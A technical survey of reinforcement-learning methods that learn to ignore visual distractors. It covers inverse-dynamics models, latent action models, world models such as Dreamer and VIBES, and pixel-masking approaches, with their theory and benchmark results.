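The first factor describes how the environment draws the image, and the last is the probability that the noise is in state ξ at that moment. Neither depends on the path, so both cancel when the classifier compares paths:

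P(path | x) = P(s | path) / Σ P(s | path′)

The sum runs over all the paths in play. The best possible prediction depends only on the task state s.

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds a set of paths that reaches every controllable state nearly as reliably as any policy could. The number of episodes it needs is at most of the order of

S² · A² · H · ln(|F| · S · A · H / δ)

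S is the number of controllable states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and |F| the number of classifiers that training can choose from. The formula does not include the number of noise states. If a background contains 20 lamps that switch on and off independently, the noise has about a million possible states. Contrastive methods that learn to tell real transitions from fake ones can end up with a separate state for each combination of lamp settings and position, while PPE still compares at most S × A paths per time step.

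The noise can still matter indirectly, because recognising a position behind a lot of clutter may take a richer set of classifiers, but the size of that set, |F|, appears only inside the logarithm.

The near-determinism assumption is strict. The true transition probabilities may differ from deterministic ones by at most 1/(4SH) in total, which is 0.00025 for 100 states and 10-step episodes.

Efroni and colleagues tested agents on a simulated combination lock with 10 actions, where one wrong action at any step forfeits the main reward. PPE solved it for episodes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the 5- and 10-step versions. PPO without the bonus, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method solved none.

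In a 7 × 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting over the image, PPE never merged paths that led to different states once it had 200,000 episodes per time step. That is a lot of data for a grid with fewer than 200 controllable states, so the guarantee concerns how the amount of data needed grows and does not ensure that the amount is small.

### Exploration must not react to the noise

The cancellation works only if the noise does not influence the agent's choices. Efroni and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The noise is like a lamp that is on in half of the episodes and never changes during an episode. The controllable state starts at 1. Pressing a button changes it to 0, and doing nothing leaves it at 1.

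If the agent presses the button only when the lamp is on, only two situations are possible at the second step: lamp on with state 0, and lamp off with state 1. Each occurs half the time. If the lamp and the state were independent, all four combinations would each occur a quarter of the time. The agent's policy has made the lamp and the state correlated, although the lamp has no effect on the button and the button has no effect on the lamp.

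An inverse model trained on this data can predict the action from the lamp alone, so an encoder that kept the lamp and dropped the controllable state would have a loss of 0. PPE avoids this because its paths are fixed before the episode starts, so the actions can't depend on anything the agent observes.

Most agents choose actions based on their images. If an agent has already learned to follow a background cue, its actions will correlate with that cue in its own experience, and an inverse model trained on this experience may preserve the cue instead of removing it.

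### AC-State: no resets, and a limit on the representation

PPE has to restart from the same state again and again, which a robot in a home cannot do. The method that Lamb and colleagues propose, AC-State (Agent Control-Endogenous State), learns from one continuous stream of experience. It picks a random gap k between 1 and a maximum K, and predicts the first action taken on the way from one observation to the other:

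L = −log P(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+k}); k)

This loss alone does not force the encoder to discard noise, because an encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. In practice, it adds noise to the representation and then rounds it to the nearest entry in a learned list, which limits how much information the representation can hold.

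The proof requires a finite number of controllable states, deterministic transitions and a route of at most D steps between any two states. These conditions rule out continuous control and irreversible events, such as a robot breaking. The agent must also explore widely, without reacting to the noise. Random actions don't react to the noise but can explore slowly, so AC-State can also use its learned representation to plan routes to rarely visited states. Only the first action of each trip is random, and the model learns to predict that action.

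AC-State perfectly recovered the robot arm's nine positions. It also learned to follow the arm when the picture included a television, flashing lights and moving toys. In another test, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own moving agent. When trained on one agent's actions, AC-State kept that agent's position and discarded the other eight. When a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, random exploration failed to cover the maze, but planned exploration reached all of it.

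### Fixed datasets

Islam and colleagues applied multi-step inverse models to fixed datasets with ACRO, a method that uses continuous representations. With fixed data, nobody can choose how the agent explores, so neither condition on exploration is guaranteed to hold. The recorded driver may have reacted to the weather, and some actions may never occur in some states.

Another problem arises with expert recordings if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, because the inverse model can then predict the action from the first observation alone. It becomes a form of behavioural cloning, and the encoder needs to keep only information that predicts the expert's action, whether or not that information caused the action. The approach can still do well on expert data, as it did on Zang and colleagues' recordings of expert walking.

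### How long the gap has to be

Lamb and colleagues proved their result for gaps of up to D steps. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang show that a maximum gap of D can be too short. One of their examples amounts to two one-way loops that share a junction, J. The short loop runs J → X → J, and the long loop runs J → Y → Z → J. The agent has a choice only at J, and it can get from any state to any other in at most three steps, so D = 3.

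To learn that X and Z are different, the model needs a starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. From the junction, this first happens after four steps:

- J → Y → Z → J → X, which starts with the long loop
- J → X → J → Y → Z, which starts with the short loop

With gaps of up to three steps, the encoder can merge X and Z without penalty. If it did, the agent could not tell Z from X, even if a reward were available only at Z.

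Levine and colleagues prove that if any gap is enough, a gap of 2D² + D steps is enough. That is 21 steps for D = 3 and 210 for D = 10, although most environments need far fewer.

No gap is long enough in some environments. For example, if a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right every turn, it is always on its starting colour after an even number of moves and on the other colour after an odd number. No starting square can lead to both a white square and a black square in the same number of moves, so the inverse loss may never separate them.

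ACDF addresses this by adding a loss that trains the model to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. On an image-based grid world with this kind of periodic movement, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in 1. On the ordinary maze test, both methods succeeded in all 20 runs.

Levine and colleagues describe these failures as edge cases, since AC-State should work with gaps of D steps if the agent can stay put in even one state. The problem is therefore more likely for a vehicle that can't stop than for a robot arm that can. In their simulations, the added loss also reduced the data needed in environments where AC-State worked.

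Newer methods don't necessarily meet these conditions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step inverse model with continuous states and actions, possibly random transitions and no limit on the number of outputs. The paper acknowledges that existing proofs for multi-step models don't cover any of these features, so only experiments support its results.

### Things the agent cannot move but has to see

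Inverse models also discard a goal marker that the agent cannot move. Efroni and colleagues prove that a policy can safely ignore the uncontrollable part of the state if the reward does not depend on it, but here the reward depends on the marker.

PPE can avoid this problem because it uses the filter only for exploration. Once it has a set of paths that reach every controllable state, a separate algorithm can learn the task from the full images, including the marker, so the policy doesn't depend on the filtered representation. Methods that train only on the filtered representation need another way to give the policy the marker.

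Data from an agent that already heads for the marker can hide the problem. The marker then predicts the action, so training the inverse model favors keeping it. But training would also favor keeping a background cue that the agent followed, so using such data isn't a reliable solution.

Two papers from 2026 study problems in which the uncontrollable part is the main thing to learn. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir. The operator decides how much water to release, and rain decides how much flows in:

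next level = level + inflow − release

The operator can't change the inflow but would do badly by ignoring it. The effect of a release is known in advance, so the operator only has to learn how the inflow behaves. The operator can observe the inflow whatever action it takes, so it doesn't need to explore deliberately.

Maran and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy. For long runs, their algorithm's regret grows like H²√(N·K), where H is the episode length and N is the number of uncontrollable states. A standard algorithm that doesn't use this structure has a bound that is larger by a factor of √(S·A), which is about 14 with S = 50 controllable states and A = 4 actions. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on N.

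In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for problems such as inventory control, where the agent can't control customer demand. They also show that the approach fails if the agent doesn't know the reward or the effect of its actions in advance. They object to filtering because it can discard useful information and produce a worse policy.

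These results are consistent with PPE's guarantee. PPE assumes that the uncontrollable part is irrelevant and has to discover how actions work, so the amount of data it needs depends on the number of controllable states. The 2026 algorithms are given how actions work and have to learn the uncontrollable part, so the amount of data they need depends on the size of that part. They also receive the two parts as separate variables. An agent that sees a goal marker and a pond full of ducks in one image would first have to work out which is which, and neither action prediction nor these algorithms can do that without using the reward.

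### Noise that the agent triggers

In *CIG*, the "drop" action triggers random floor colours. These colours reveal which action the agent took, so training an inverse model to predict actions encourages it to represent them.

The exploration method ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) gives the agent a bonus when it fails to predict the next representation. ICM builds that representation with a one-step inverse model, which should filter out a television that changes by itself but can't filter out one that changes channel whenever the agent presses a button. If each press brings up new random colours, the agent can never learn to predict them, so it can keep collecting the bonus by pressing the button.

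With this kind of noise, ICM's success rate was near zero on all three grid-world tasks. On a maze exploration task with a simulated four-legged robot, ICM did reasonably well without the noise but barely got beyond the starting area with it. The noise reduced ICM's performance only moderately on a button puzzle.

Ensemble methods held up much better. They train several models to predict what comes next and reward the agent when the models disagree. For random colours, all the models eventually learn the same average prediction, so the disagreement and the bonus disappear. This fixes the bonus but doesn't remove the colours from the representation.

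A brake light is an even easier cue for an inverse model. If the light in the next frame shows whether the driver just braked, a one-step model can predict braking perfectly from the light and ignore the road. If the frames are five steps apart and the model must predict the first action, the light in the later frame shows only the fifth, so the model has to use the car's position and speed. Longer gaps therefore stop the model from encoding the light instead of the task state, but the one-step examples in the training mix still encourage it to encode the light as well.

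### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Everything so far assumes that the data includes the agent's actions. Most videos don't include them, so latent action models are trained to infer substitutes from the frames. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames and outputs a short code z, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. Developers use these codes as stand-in action labels when they pretrain vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models.

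Changing the training target from the action to the next frame undoes the filtering. The forward model must also reconstruct distractors such as moving ducks, and it can get their new positions only from the latent action z. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear models that the best possible z always depends on the noise in the next frame, provided the noise varies enough.

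They also tested LAPA, an existing latent action model, on robot recordings. Each recording had an altered copy in which a different robot made the same movement. They computed the latent action z from an original first frame and an altered second frame, then used z to predict what followed the original first frame. If z contained only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot. The predicted robot looked like the one in the altered copy instead, so z also contained the robot's appearance.

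In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) put videos behind the scene in ten simulated manipulation tasks and trained latent action models on 5,000 recordings per task, with at most 16 further recordings that included the real actions. The success rate fell almost to zero.

They then kept the cluttered input but trained the forward model to predict a clean rendering of the next frame. Success returned to the level reached without distractors, so the training target, not the network, had caused the drop.

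Clean renderings aren't available for real video, so Nikulin and colleagues instead used the internal features of a vision-language model as the target. They prompted the model to ignore the background and focus on the robot arm and the object. This approach raised the success rate up to sixfold. Results depended heavily on the choice of model, and newer models were not always better.

Features from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained without labels or prompts, were among the worst targets in tests by Nikulin and colleagues. Lee and colleagues had found that DINOv2 features helped a latent action model attend to the parts of the image that mattered for manipulation. The results may differ because the videos Nikulin and colleagues used had people moving in the background, and an encoder that picks out objects will also pick out people.

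Lee and colleagues recommend two other remedies. One is to compute z from one version of a scene and use it to predict the next frame in another version, which discourages z from encoding anything specific to one background. The other is to train z to predict a signal that the background doesn't affect, such as a small number of real action labels. They also suggest optical flow, which measures how each part of the image moves. But flow also includes the motion of a passing car, so it needs a still background or a way to separate the robot from the rest of the image.

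Real footage can be harder than either test. Nikulin and colleagues describe their distractors as correlated with the action, but they don't report any link between the background videos and what the robot does. Lee and colleagues' theory assumes that actions don't depend on the noise. A head-mounted camera violates that assumption because it tends to move when the wearer reaches for something. Action labels may not separate the two movements, since the camera's motion also helps predict the label. Footage of the same kind of reach with the camera held still would break the link between them.

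## World models that do not store the background

Latent action models pick up distractors because they have to predict whole frames, and Dreamer does too because it reconstructs every image it receives. To avoid this, researchers have mainly tried either splitting the representation so that the policy uses only part of it, or replacing reconstruction with a different training signal.

### Why reconstruction spends capacity on the background

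At each step, Dreamer minimises a loss with three terms (leaving out their weights):

L = −log p(o_t | z_t) − log p(r_t | z_t) + KL( q(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) )

Here z_t is the latent state, the model's representation of the situation. The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward. KL measures how much the distribution over z_t that the model infers after receiving the new image differs from the one it predicts beforehand.

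Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021), in *DreamerPro*, point out that the reconstruction term gives every pixel equal weight, so most of the capacity goes to whatever covers the most area. If a walker covers 5% of a 64 × 64 image, it has 205 pixels and the background has 3,891. The same reduction in average error per pixel therefore lowers the loss 19 times as much in the background as on the walker.

In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer on the cheetah-running task with its normal number of parameters, half as many and twice as many. On a plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had room for everything the task needs. On a complex background, scores were much lower but rose with each increase in size. The task was the same, so the extra capacity must have helped the model cope with the background.

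Background videos can severely reduce a world model's performance. On five control tasks that Deng and colleagues ran with and without background videos, Dreamer averaged a score of 765 on clean images and 49 with videos it had not trained on. The score fell this much even though they had multiplied the weight on the reward term by 1,000 to help the models focus on the task.

Deleting the reconstruction term works poorly as a remedy, even though the policy trains on predicted latent states and rewards and never uses the reconstructed images. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) explain that reconstruction gives the encoder a rich training signal, whereas rewards are noisy and carry little information. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the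 next action may require the whole pose.

Predicting later rewards can fill this gap, because the current pose affects later speed. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a model that learns to predict the total cost over several steps can recover a good representation and a near-optimal controller. However, they assume that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, so the proof doesn't cover distractors.

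### Splitting the latent state

Fu and colleagues' method, TIA (Task Informed Abstractions), trains two models side by side, a task model and a distractor model. Each produces an image, and a learned mask M combines them:

reconstruction = M · (task image) + (1 − M) · (distractor image)

The task model must predict the reward. The distractor model learns features from which a separate network cannot predict the reward. The distractor model still stores the background, but the policy uses only the task model's latent state.

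TIA outperformed Dreamer with video backgrounds, but its task model and distractor model can fail to separate task information from distractors. If the distractor model captures nothing, the task model has to reconstruct the whole image and TIA becomes Dreamer. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues also train the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. If this loss is weighted too heavily, the distractor model captures the task information too. On the control tasks, they had to tune this balance separately for each environment.

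*AD3* (2024) describes a related problem with the whole-image loss, which assumes that distractors fill most of the picture. When the distractor is a second copy of the agent, the two take up about equal space, and the models may swap roles. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) sets up harder tests of this kind for navigation, block pushing and a robot arm. Several distractors that resemble the target move independently, and their number increases over nine difficulty levels while the task stays the same.

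*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides the latent state by controllability and relevance to the reward, as Pendharkar later did. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is both controllable and relevant, the bird it scares away is only controllable, and the weather is only relevant. Only the curtain matters for choosing the action, because opening it is best in any weather.

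A world model can safely drop a factor the agent can't control only if the factor doesn't influence what the agent does control and its effect on the reward is added separately to the rest. The weather meets this condition, but a traffic light doesn't, because it determines whether the agent should drive on. The target in the reaching task doesn't either, because the reward depends on the distance between the target and the arm.

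The method puts a larger penalty on information stored in the part that the policy uses, so anything the other part can hold tends to end up there. Wang and colleagues mostly used a version that removes only uncontrollable information, because the version that also removes things like the bird took longer to train and sometimes did worse.

They compared the methods on three control tasks, with these average returns:

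| Distractor | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 | 770 | 849 |
| Background video | 598 | 407 | 228 |
| Video and a reward signal disturbed by the background | 563 | 261 | 212 |
| Video and a shaking camera | 254 | 152 | 99 |

A shaking camera moves the agent and the background together, so TIA can't separate them with a mask. TIA also failed on the reaching task with background video. Its distractor model must not predict the reward, but it can still capture the arm, because the arm's position is a poor predictor of the reward unless the target's position is also known.

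Denoised MDP did better in all three distracted settings, but its score also fell sharply when the camera shook. CURL, which learns by matching random crops of the same image, scored 390 in that setting, possibly because random crops resemble camera shake. Denoised MDP also cannot cleanly separate signal from noise when the same outside process drives both.

### Replacing reconstruction

**DreamerPro**, by Deng and colleagues, learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and assigns each frame to the prototypes it most resembles. The latent state predicts this assignment instead of the image, which is a much simpler task. The assignments must be spread evenly over the prototypes, which prevents the model from treating all frames alike. On the five tasks where Dreamer's score fell from 765 to 49, DreamerPro's fell from 865 to 541. But the prototype loss does not separate the task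 from the background, so a prototype could represent a type of scenery.

RePo (Zhu et al., 2023) keeps Dreamer's reward and KL terms but drops reconstruction. It limits how much the latent state can learn from each new image beyond what the previous state and action predict. The pictures on a television are hard to predict, so storing them uses up this allowance, and the model keeps them only if they help predict the reward. Storing a smoothly swimming duck uses less of it, so the limit is probably weaker against predictable distractors.

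Zhu and colleagues found that RePo's encoder still fails when the surroundings change drastically. To fix this, they leave the dynamics model and policy unchanged and retrain the encoder on mostly unlabelled images from the new environment, so that its outputs again resemble those from training.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) introduces **HRSSM**, which hides random blocks of the video and trains the latent state of the masked video to match that of the full video. It adds a bisimulation loss because random masks can hide something important. Sun and colleagues suspect that this happened in the pole-swinging task, where the pole is small and HRSSM did slightly worse than two other methods.

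### How VIBES works

VIBES, the world model of Freed and colleagues, replaces reconstruction with a test of whether the latent state contains enough information. Training maximises the sum over time of

log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) + log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log p_adv(z_t | full history)

The first term measures reward sufficiency, meaning that the latent state and action must be enough to predict the reward. The other two terms measure dynamics sufficiency by comparing two predictions of the next latent state. The dynamics model predicts it from the previous latent state and action, while the adversary, a separate network, also receives all the earlier images and actions.

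Suppose the latent state records the position of the car ahead but not its speed. The dynamics model can't accurately predict where the car will be next, so it might assign the true next state a probability density of 2. The adversary can infer the speed from earlier frames and might assign it a density of 8. The difference, ln 2 − ln 8 = −1.39, is a penalty that trains the encoder to include the speed. Once it does, both predictions can reach 8 and the penalty disappears.

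Training doesn't penalize the model for leaving out the ducks, because neither network has to predict something that isn't in the latent state, or for keeping them, as long as the latent state holds enough to predict their movements. The pressure to drop them arises because the latent state can hold only a limited amount of information, so space used for ducks isn't available for cars. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. Vectors that differ by much less than the noise become indistinguishable, which limits how much information the latent state can hold.

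The adversary has a higher learning rate than the encoder so that it stays close to the best possible prediction. It is needed only during training. On the cheetah task, its advantage over the dynamics model shrank about 15-fold over training but never disappeared.

### What the theorems do not show

Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals a constant minus two penalties. One is the sufficiency violation, Δ, which is the information about the reward and the next latent state that the full history contains but the current latent state does not. The other is the error of the learned models. If both penalties can reach zero and the data cover all histories and actions, the best encoder gives two histories the same representation only if they are bisimilar.

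The encoder in their experiments can't meet this condition. Its Gaussian noise makes every latent value possible after every history, so Δ could be zero only if the reward didn't depend on the history. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case. For the actual encoder, the proof shows only that the objective favours a smaller Δ. Nobody can measure Δ directly, and Freed and colleagues don't derive a limit on how much a given Δ could reduce the return.

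The theory doesn't cover the bottleneck, so neither result implies that the encoder discards distractors. The objective also doesn't prevent all histories from collapsing to the same point when the agent never finds a reward, which can also happen with bisimulation distances.

### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues used the suite's easier setting, with the background, colours and camera all changing over time. They trained on four videos and tested on four others. The table shows average returns after 500,000 environment steps. The results for CoRe, a contrastive world model, come from an earlier paper.

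| Method | Six tasks | Reach a target | Walk | Spin an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 | 670 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 | 469 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 | 688 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 | 713 |
| VIBES with reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 | 639 | 347 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 | 332 | 547 | 33 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 | 10 |

VIBES has the highest average, and its lead over every other method is statistically significant. But its 102-point lead over HRSSM comes mostly from two tasks, reaching (about 55 points) and catching a ball in a cup (about 42). Reaching is the only task on which VIBES beat HRSSM by a statistically significant margin.

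The ablations suggest that the adversary isn't the main reason for the high score. VIBES with reconstruction already beats DreamerV3 by 140 points, probably because of differences in architecture. Dropping reconstruction adds 189 points, and the adversary adds another 95. The version with reconstruction does nearly as well as the full method on the cheetah task and somewhat better on walking, which Freed and colleagues leave unexplained.

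Deng and colleagues consider the suite's backgrounds easier than those in their own tests, partly because the suite uses fewer videos. The result of 701 is therefore weak evidence of how well VIBES would handle more varied footage.

Only VIBES, with or without its adversary, solved the reaching task. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods neglect the target because they focus on what the agent's actions influence, and those actions don't move the target. VIBES has to keep the target because the reward depends on it. This fits Pendharkar's synthetic experiments, in which training without reward tended to lose such features.

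Reward prediction can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and HRSSM also learn to predict rewards. Freed and colleagues didn't test whether the other methods' latent states lacked the target, but they did examine their own method's. Scenes whose latent states were close together usually had the arm in the same pose relative to the target, with different backgrounds. Some of these scenes were rotated versions of each other, so the encoder had apparently learned that rotating the arm and target together doesn't change the correct action.

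### Dreamer does well in front of still rooms

Realistic ManiSkill is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. The scene changes between episodes but stays still during each one. Freed and colleagues ran six seeds per task:

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift a cube | Turn a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
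| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |

DreamerV3-12M scored higher than VIBES on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3-12M had about three times as many parameters and about twice as many environment interactions (203,000 against 100,000), although both methods made about the same number of training updates.

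Freed and colleagues then checked whether each model had stored the room. For each frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar latent states and measured the share that showed the same room. This share was about 41% for DreamerV3-12M on both tasks. For VIBES it was 8% on the cube task and 6% on the tap task, compared with roughly 1% for an encoder that stores nothing about the room. The check works on any trained encoder if the backgrounds are labelled.

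DreamerV3-12M therefore stored much of the background and still did at least as well as VIBES. Storing a distractor seems to hurt mainly when it crowds out something else. The far lower scores of DreamerV3-1M fit this explanation, since a small model has less capacity. A still room is also easy to predict from one frame to the next, unlike a video. But training and testing used the same 88 rooms, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would do in a new room.

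The result also casts doubt on earlier comparisons. Sun and colleagues reported a score of 138 for DreamerV3 on the tap task, against 278 for HRSSM. They used an unofficial version of the code, while Freed and colleagues used the official one and got 851. Different amounts of training experience may explain part of the gap, but beating the weaker baseline does not show that a method beats Dreamer.

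### A representation built for one reward

Freed and colleagues acknowledge that a latent state built for one reward may lack information needed for another task. An encoder trained to lift a cube can discard the position of a tap behind it, so a robot that later has to turn the tap would need a new representation. Dreamer 4 instead learns general representations from unlabelled video, which requires much larger models and datasets.

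Some methods filter without a reward. By default, *StarWM* (2026) favours what the agent controls and what is predictable over time, and it can add a reward signal when one is available. *CF-JEPA* keeps the controllable part of the state and takes each task as a goal image, so the same model can be used for different goals. This also avoids the problem with the reaching target, because the goal image shows where the arm should end up. But a goal image can't supply information that changes during the task, such as the state of a traffic light.

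## Masking irrelevant pixels

A mask blanks out irrelevant pixels before they reach the policy, so the encoder doesn't have to learn to ignore them. The simplest mask is the black rectangle that Song and colleagues put over the Sonic scoreboard. It worked because they knew which pixels to cover, and those pixels never moved. For a walking robot or a ball in flight, the mask has to change with every frame, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce it.

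### A mask learned from reward

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2023) puts a small network, the Masker, in front of an otherwise ordinary SAC agent. The Masker takes one frame at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent multiplies the pixel by that number, so 0 turns it black and 1 leaves it unchanged. The Masker adds about 0.2% to the agent's parameter count and needs no labels or separate loss.

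MaDi builds on SVEA, which trains the critic on clean and altered images. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent masks the current frames, acts on them, and stores the unmasked frames with the action and the reward.
2. It draws a batch of stored frames and updates the actor on them without augmentation.
3. It makes a copy of each frame, blended half and half with a random photograph.
4. It masks both versions and measures the critic's error on each.
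5. The gradient of this error updates the critic, the encoder and the Masker together.

If the Masker darkens a pixel that the critic's estimate depends on, the error rises and later updates brighten the pixel again. Background pixels get darker because the photographs change their values while the critic's target stays the same. For example, a background pixel with the value 0.2 becomes 0.1 when blended with a black photograph pixel and 0.6 when blended with a white one. If the Masker multiplies the blended pixel by 0.1, the critic receives 0.01 or 0.06, so the photograph has much less influence on its estimate.

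Grooten and colleagues trained agents on clean images of six control tasks, then tested them with a video in place of everything behind the body. The average returns over five seeds were:

| | Without photographs in training | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No Masker | 175 | 481 |
| Masker | 183 | 664 |

The Masker had almost no effect by itself. Combined with the photographs, it raised the average return by 38%, but the gains varied widely by task. The return for catching a ball in a cup rose from 327 to 758, while the return for walking didn't improve (526 to 504).

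MaDi and SVEA also each trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red dot on a monitor, and were then tested with videos playing behind the dot. Near the end of an episode with videos, MaDi earned a reward of 0.74 per step and SVEA earned 0.47. MaDi was already ahead on the plain screen, 1.95 to 1.18, so each method lost about 60% of its reward when the videos were added.

### Why a reward-trained mask keeps a spurious cue

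Suppose a clock in the corner shows a number c, and during training the value of every situation happens to equal c. Let m be the mask's value over the clock and w the critic's weight on it. The critic's estimate is m·w·c, and its loss and gradient are

L = (m·w·c − c)²

∂L/∂m = 2w·c²·(m·w − 1)

The gradient is negative whenever w is positive and m·w is below 1, so gradient descent raises m and uncovers the clock. The photographs don't prevent this because they cover the whole frame, so they disturb the clock no more than they disturb the game character, and large digits stay readable at half strength.

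Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could take any value without changing the optimal policy or its value. The clock meets this definition, but the training rule keeps it anyway. None of their tests includes a cue that predicts reward, so the argument comes only from the mathematics. To look for the problem, an auditor can check whether the mask leaves a counter or timer bright, then feed the agent false values for it.

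Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, take the mask from the agent's own saliency map. Their method, SGQN, keeps the few percent of pixels that most affect the critic's estimate and adds two losses:

- A consistency loss, (Q(o, a) − Q(M ⊙ o, a))², penalises the critic if its estimate changes when the mask M blacks out everything else.
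- A prediction loss trains the encoder to work out the clean image's mask from a copy blended with a photograph.

SGQN uses the mask only during training, and the trained agent receives whole images. On five tasks with the hard videos, SGQN averaged 748 and SVEA 468. Plain SAC scored 126, and adding either loss alone raised this to 362 or 375, so the two losses work better together.

Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN assumes the early saliency maps are reasonably good. If the critic already relies on the clock, the clock's digits will be among the most salient pixels, and the consistency loss will strengthen the shortcut by training the critic to use the clock and little else. Saliency maps are also a shaky basis for a mask because they poorly matched the effect of changing the score in Atrey and colleagues' tests.

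SGQN also requires the user to choose what fraction of pixels to keep. Grooten and colleagues kept 5% for large bodies and 2% for small ones, and 2% of an 84 × 84 image is 141 pixels. They found the method sensitive to this setting. On the finger-spinning task with mild videos, they measured a score of 592 for SGQN, while Bertoin and colleagues had reported 956. The two groups' scores for SVEA were much closer (645 and 723).

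### A mask from a segmentation model

A segmentation model labels which pixels belong to which object, so a person can say in advance what to keep. Kim and colleagues use one in Segmentation Dreamer, which changes the image that DreamerV3 has to reconstruct and leaves its input alone. It works like this:

1. A person marks the relevant objects in one to ten example images, and the segmentation model adapts to them. (In the experiments, the simulator supplied the examples.)
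2. For each training frame, the segmentation model produces a mask, and blacking out everything else gives a target image.
3. The world model receives the whole frame but learns to reconstruct only the target image, so storing the background no longer helps.
4. A second decoder learns to predict the mask from the latent state. Its gradient stops there, so it doesn't alter the latent state.
5. Where this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model doesn't, training ignores the reconstruction error.
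6. The policy learns inside the world model, as in Dreamer. The finished agent doesn't need the segmentation model.

Step 5 deals with flicker in the masks. The segmentation model treats each frame separately, so a walker's foot can disappear from the mask for a few frames, and the world model would then learn to reconstruct a walker with no foot. The second decoder uses a latent state that carries information from earlier frames, so it is less likely to lose the foot.

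Kim and colleagues put driving videos behind six control tasks and tested on videos they had kept out of training. DreamerV3 failed on all six. With perfect masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer did about as well on most tasks as a DreamerV3 trained without any distractors. The table shows the returns when the segmentation model had only one example image, averaged over four seeds:

| Task | Mask on the target | Mask on the target and the input | Mask on the target, without step 5 |
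|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 730 | 565 | 719 |
| Swing up a pole, rare rewards | 521 | 457 | 408 |
| Cheetah runs | 619 | 524 | 486 |
| Hopper stands | 846 | 689 | 790 |
| Reach a target | 597 | 642 | 415 |
| Walker runs | 730 | 589 | 557 |
| Average | 674 | 578 | 563 |

Masking the input gave worse results on every task except reaching, where the standard errors are larger than the difference. When the mask is also applied to the input, any segmentation error hides part of the task from the agent at that moment. Kim and colleagues plotted return against mask quality for individual test episodes and found that return fell much faster as mask quality declined when the input was masked.

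The errors can also compound. A poor policy often left the pole at the edge of the track, partly out of view, where the segmentation model did even worse. In a deployed agent, this would show up as episodes that go well until the mask suddenly shrinks, so it makes sense to log the mask's area in every frame.

Leaving the input unmasked also has a drawback, which couldn't have shown up in these tests because the videos were unrelated to reward. The encoder still receives the clock in the corner, so if the clock predicts reward, training the world model to predict reward can bring the clock into the latent state. Masking the clock out of the input would prevent this.

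### Objects that the mask leaves out

Masking requires someone to decide which pixels matter, and it's easy to get this wrong. On the running cheetah task, Kim and colleagues first marked only the cheetah's body as relevant. Even with perfect masks, the agent got lower returns than DreamerV3 did without distractors. The ground also affects how the cheetah moves, and when they added it to the mask, the agent learned faster and closed most of the gap.

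The segmentation model has particular trouble with small objects. In the reaching task, one example image wasn't enough for it to find the small arm and target. It can also confuse relevant objects with others that look similar. For some tasks, nobody can list all the relevant objects. A self-driving car, for example, has to avoid obstacles, which could be almost anything.

Masking an object that the agent needs doesn't always lower its training score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduces OCCAM, a method that draws boxes around the objects in Atari frames and blacks out the rest. The mask agents in the HackAtari tests use this method. In River Raid the player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks, but OCCAM's masks remove the river. The masked agent still scored 7,939, against 7,849 for an agent with the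 full image, because it could learn the river's course by playing. On a changed course, the masked agent scored 2,904 and the agent with the full image scored 6,689.

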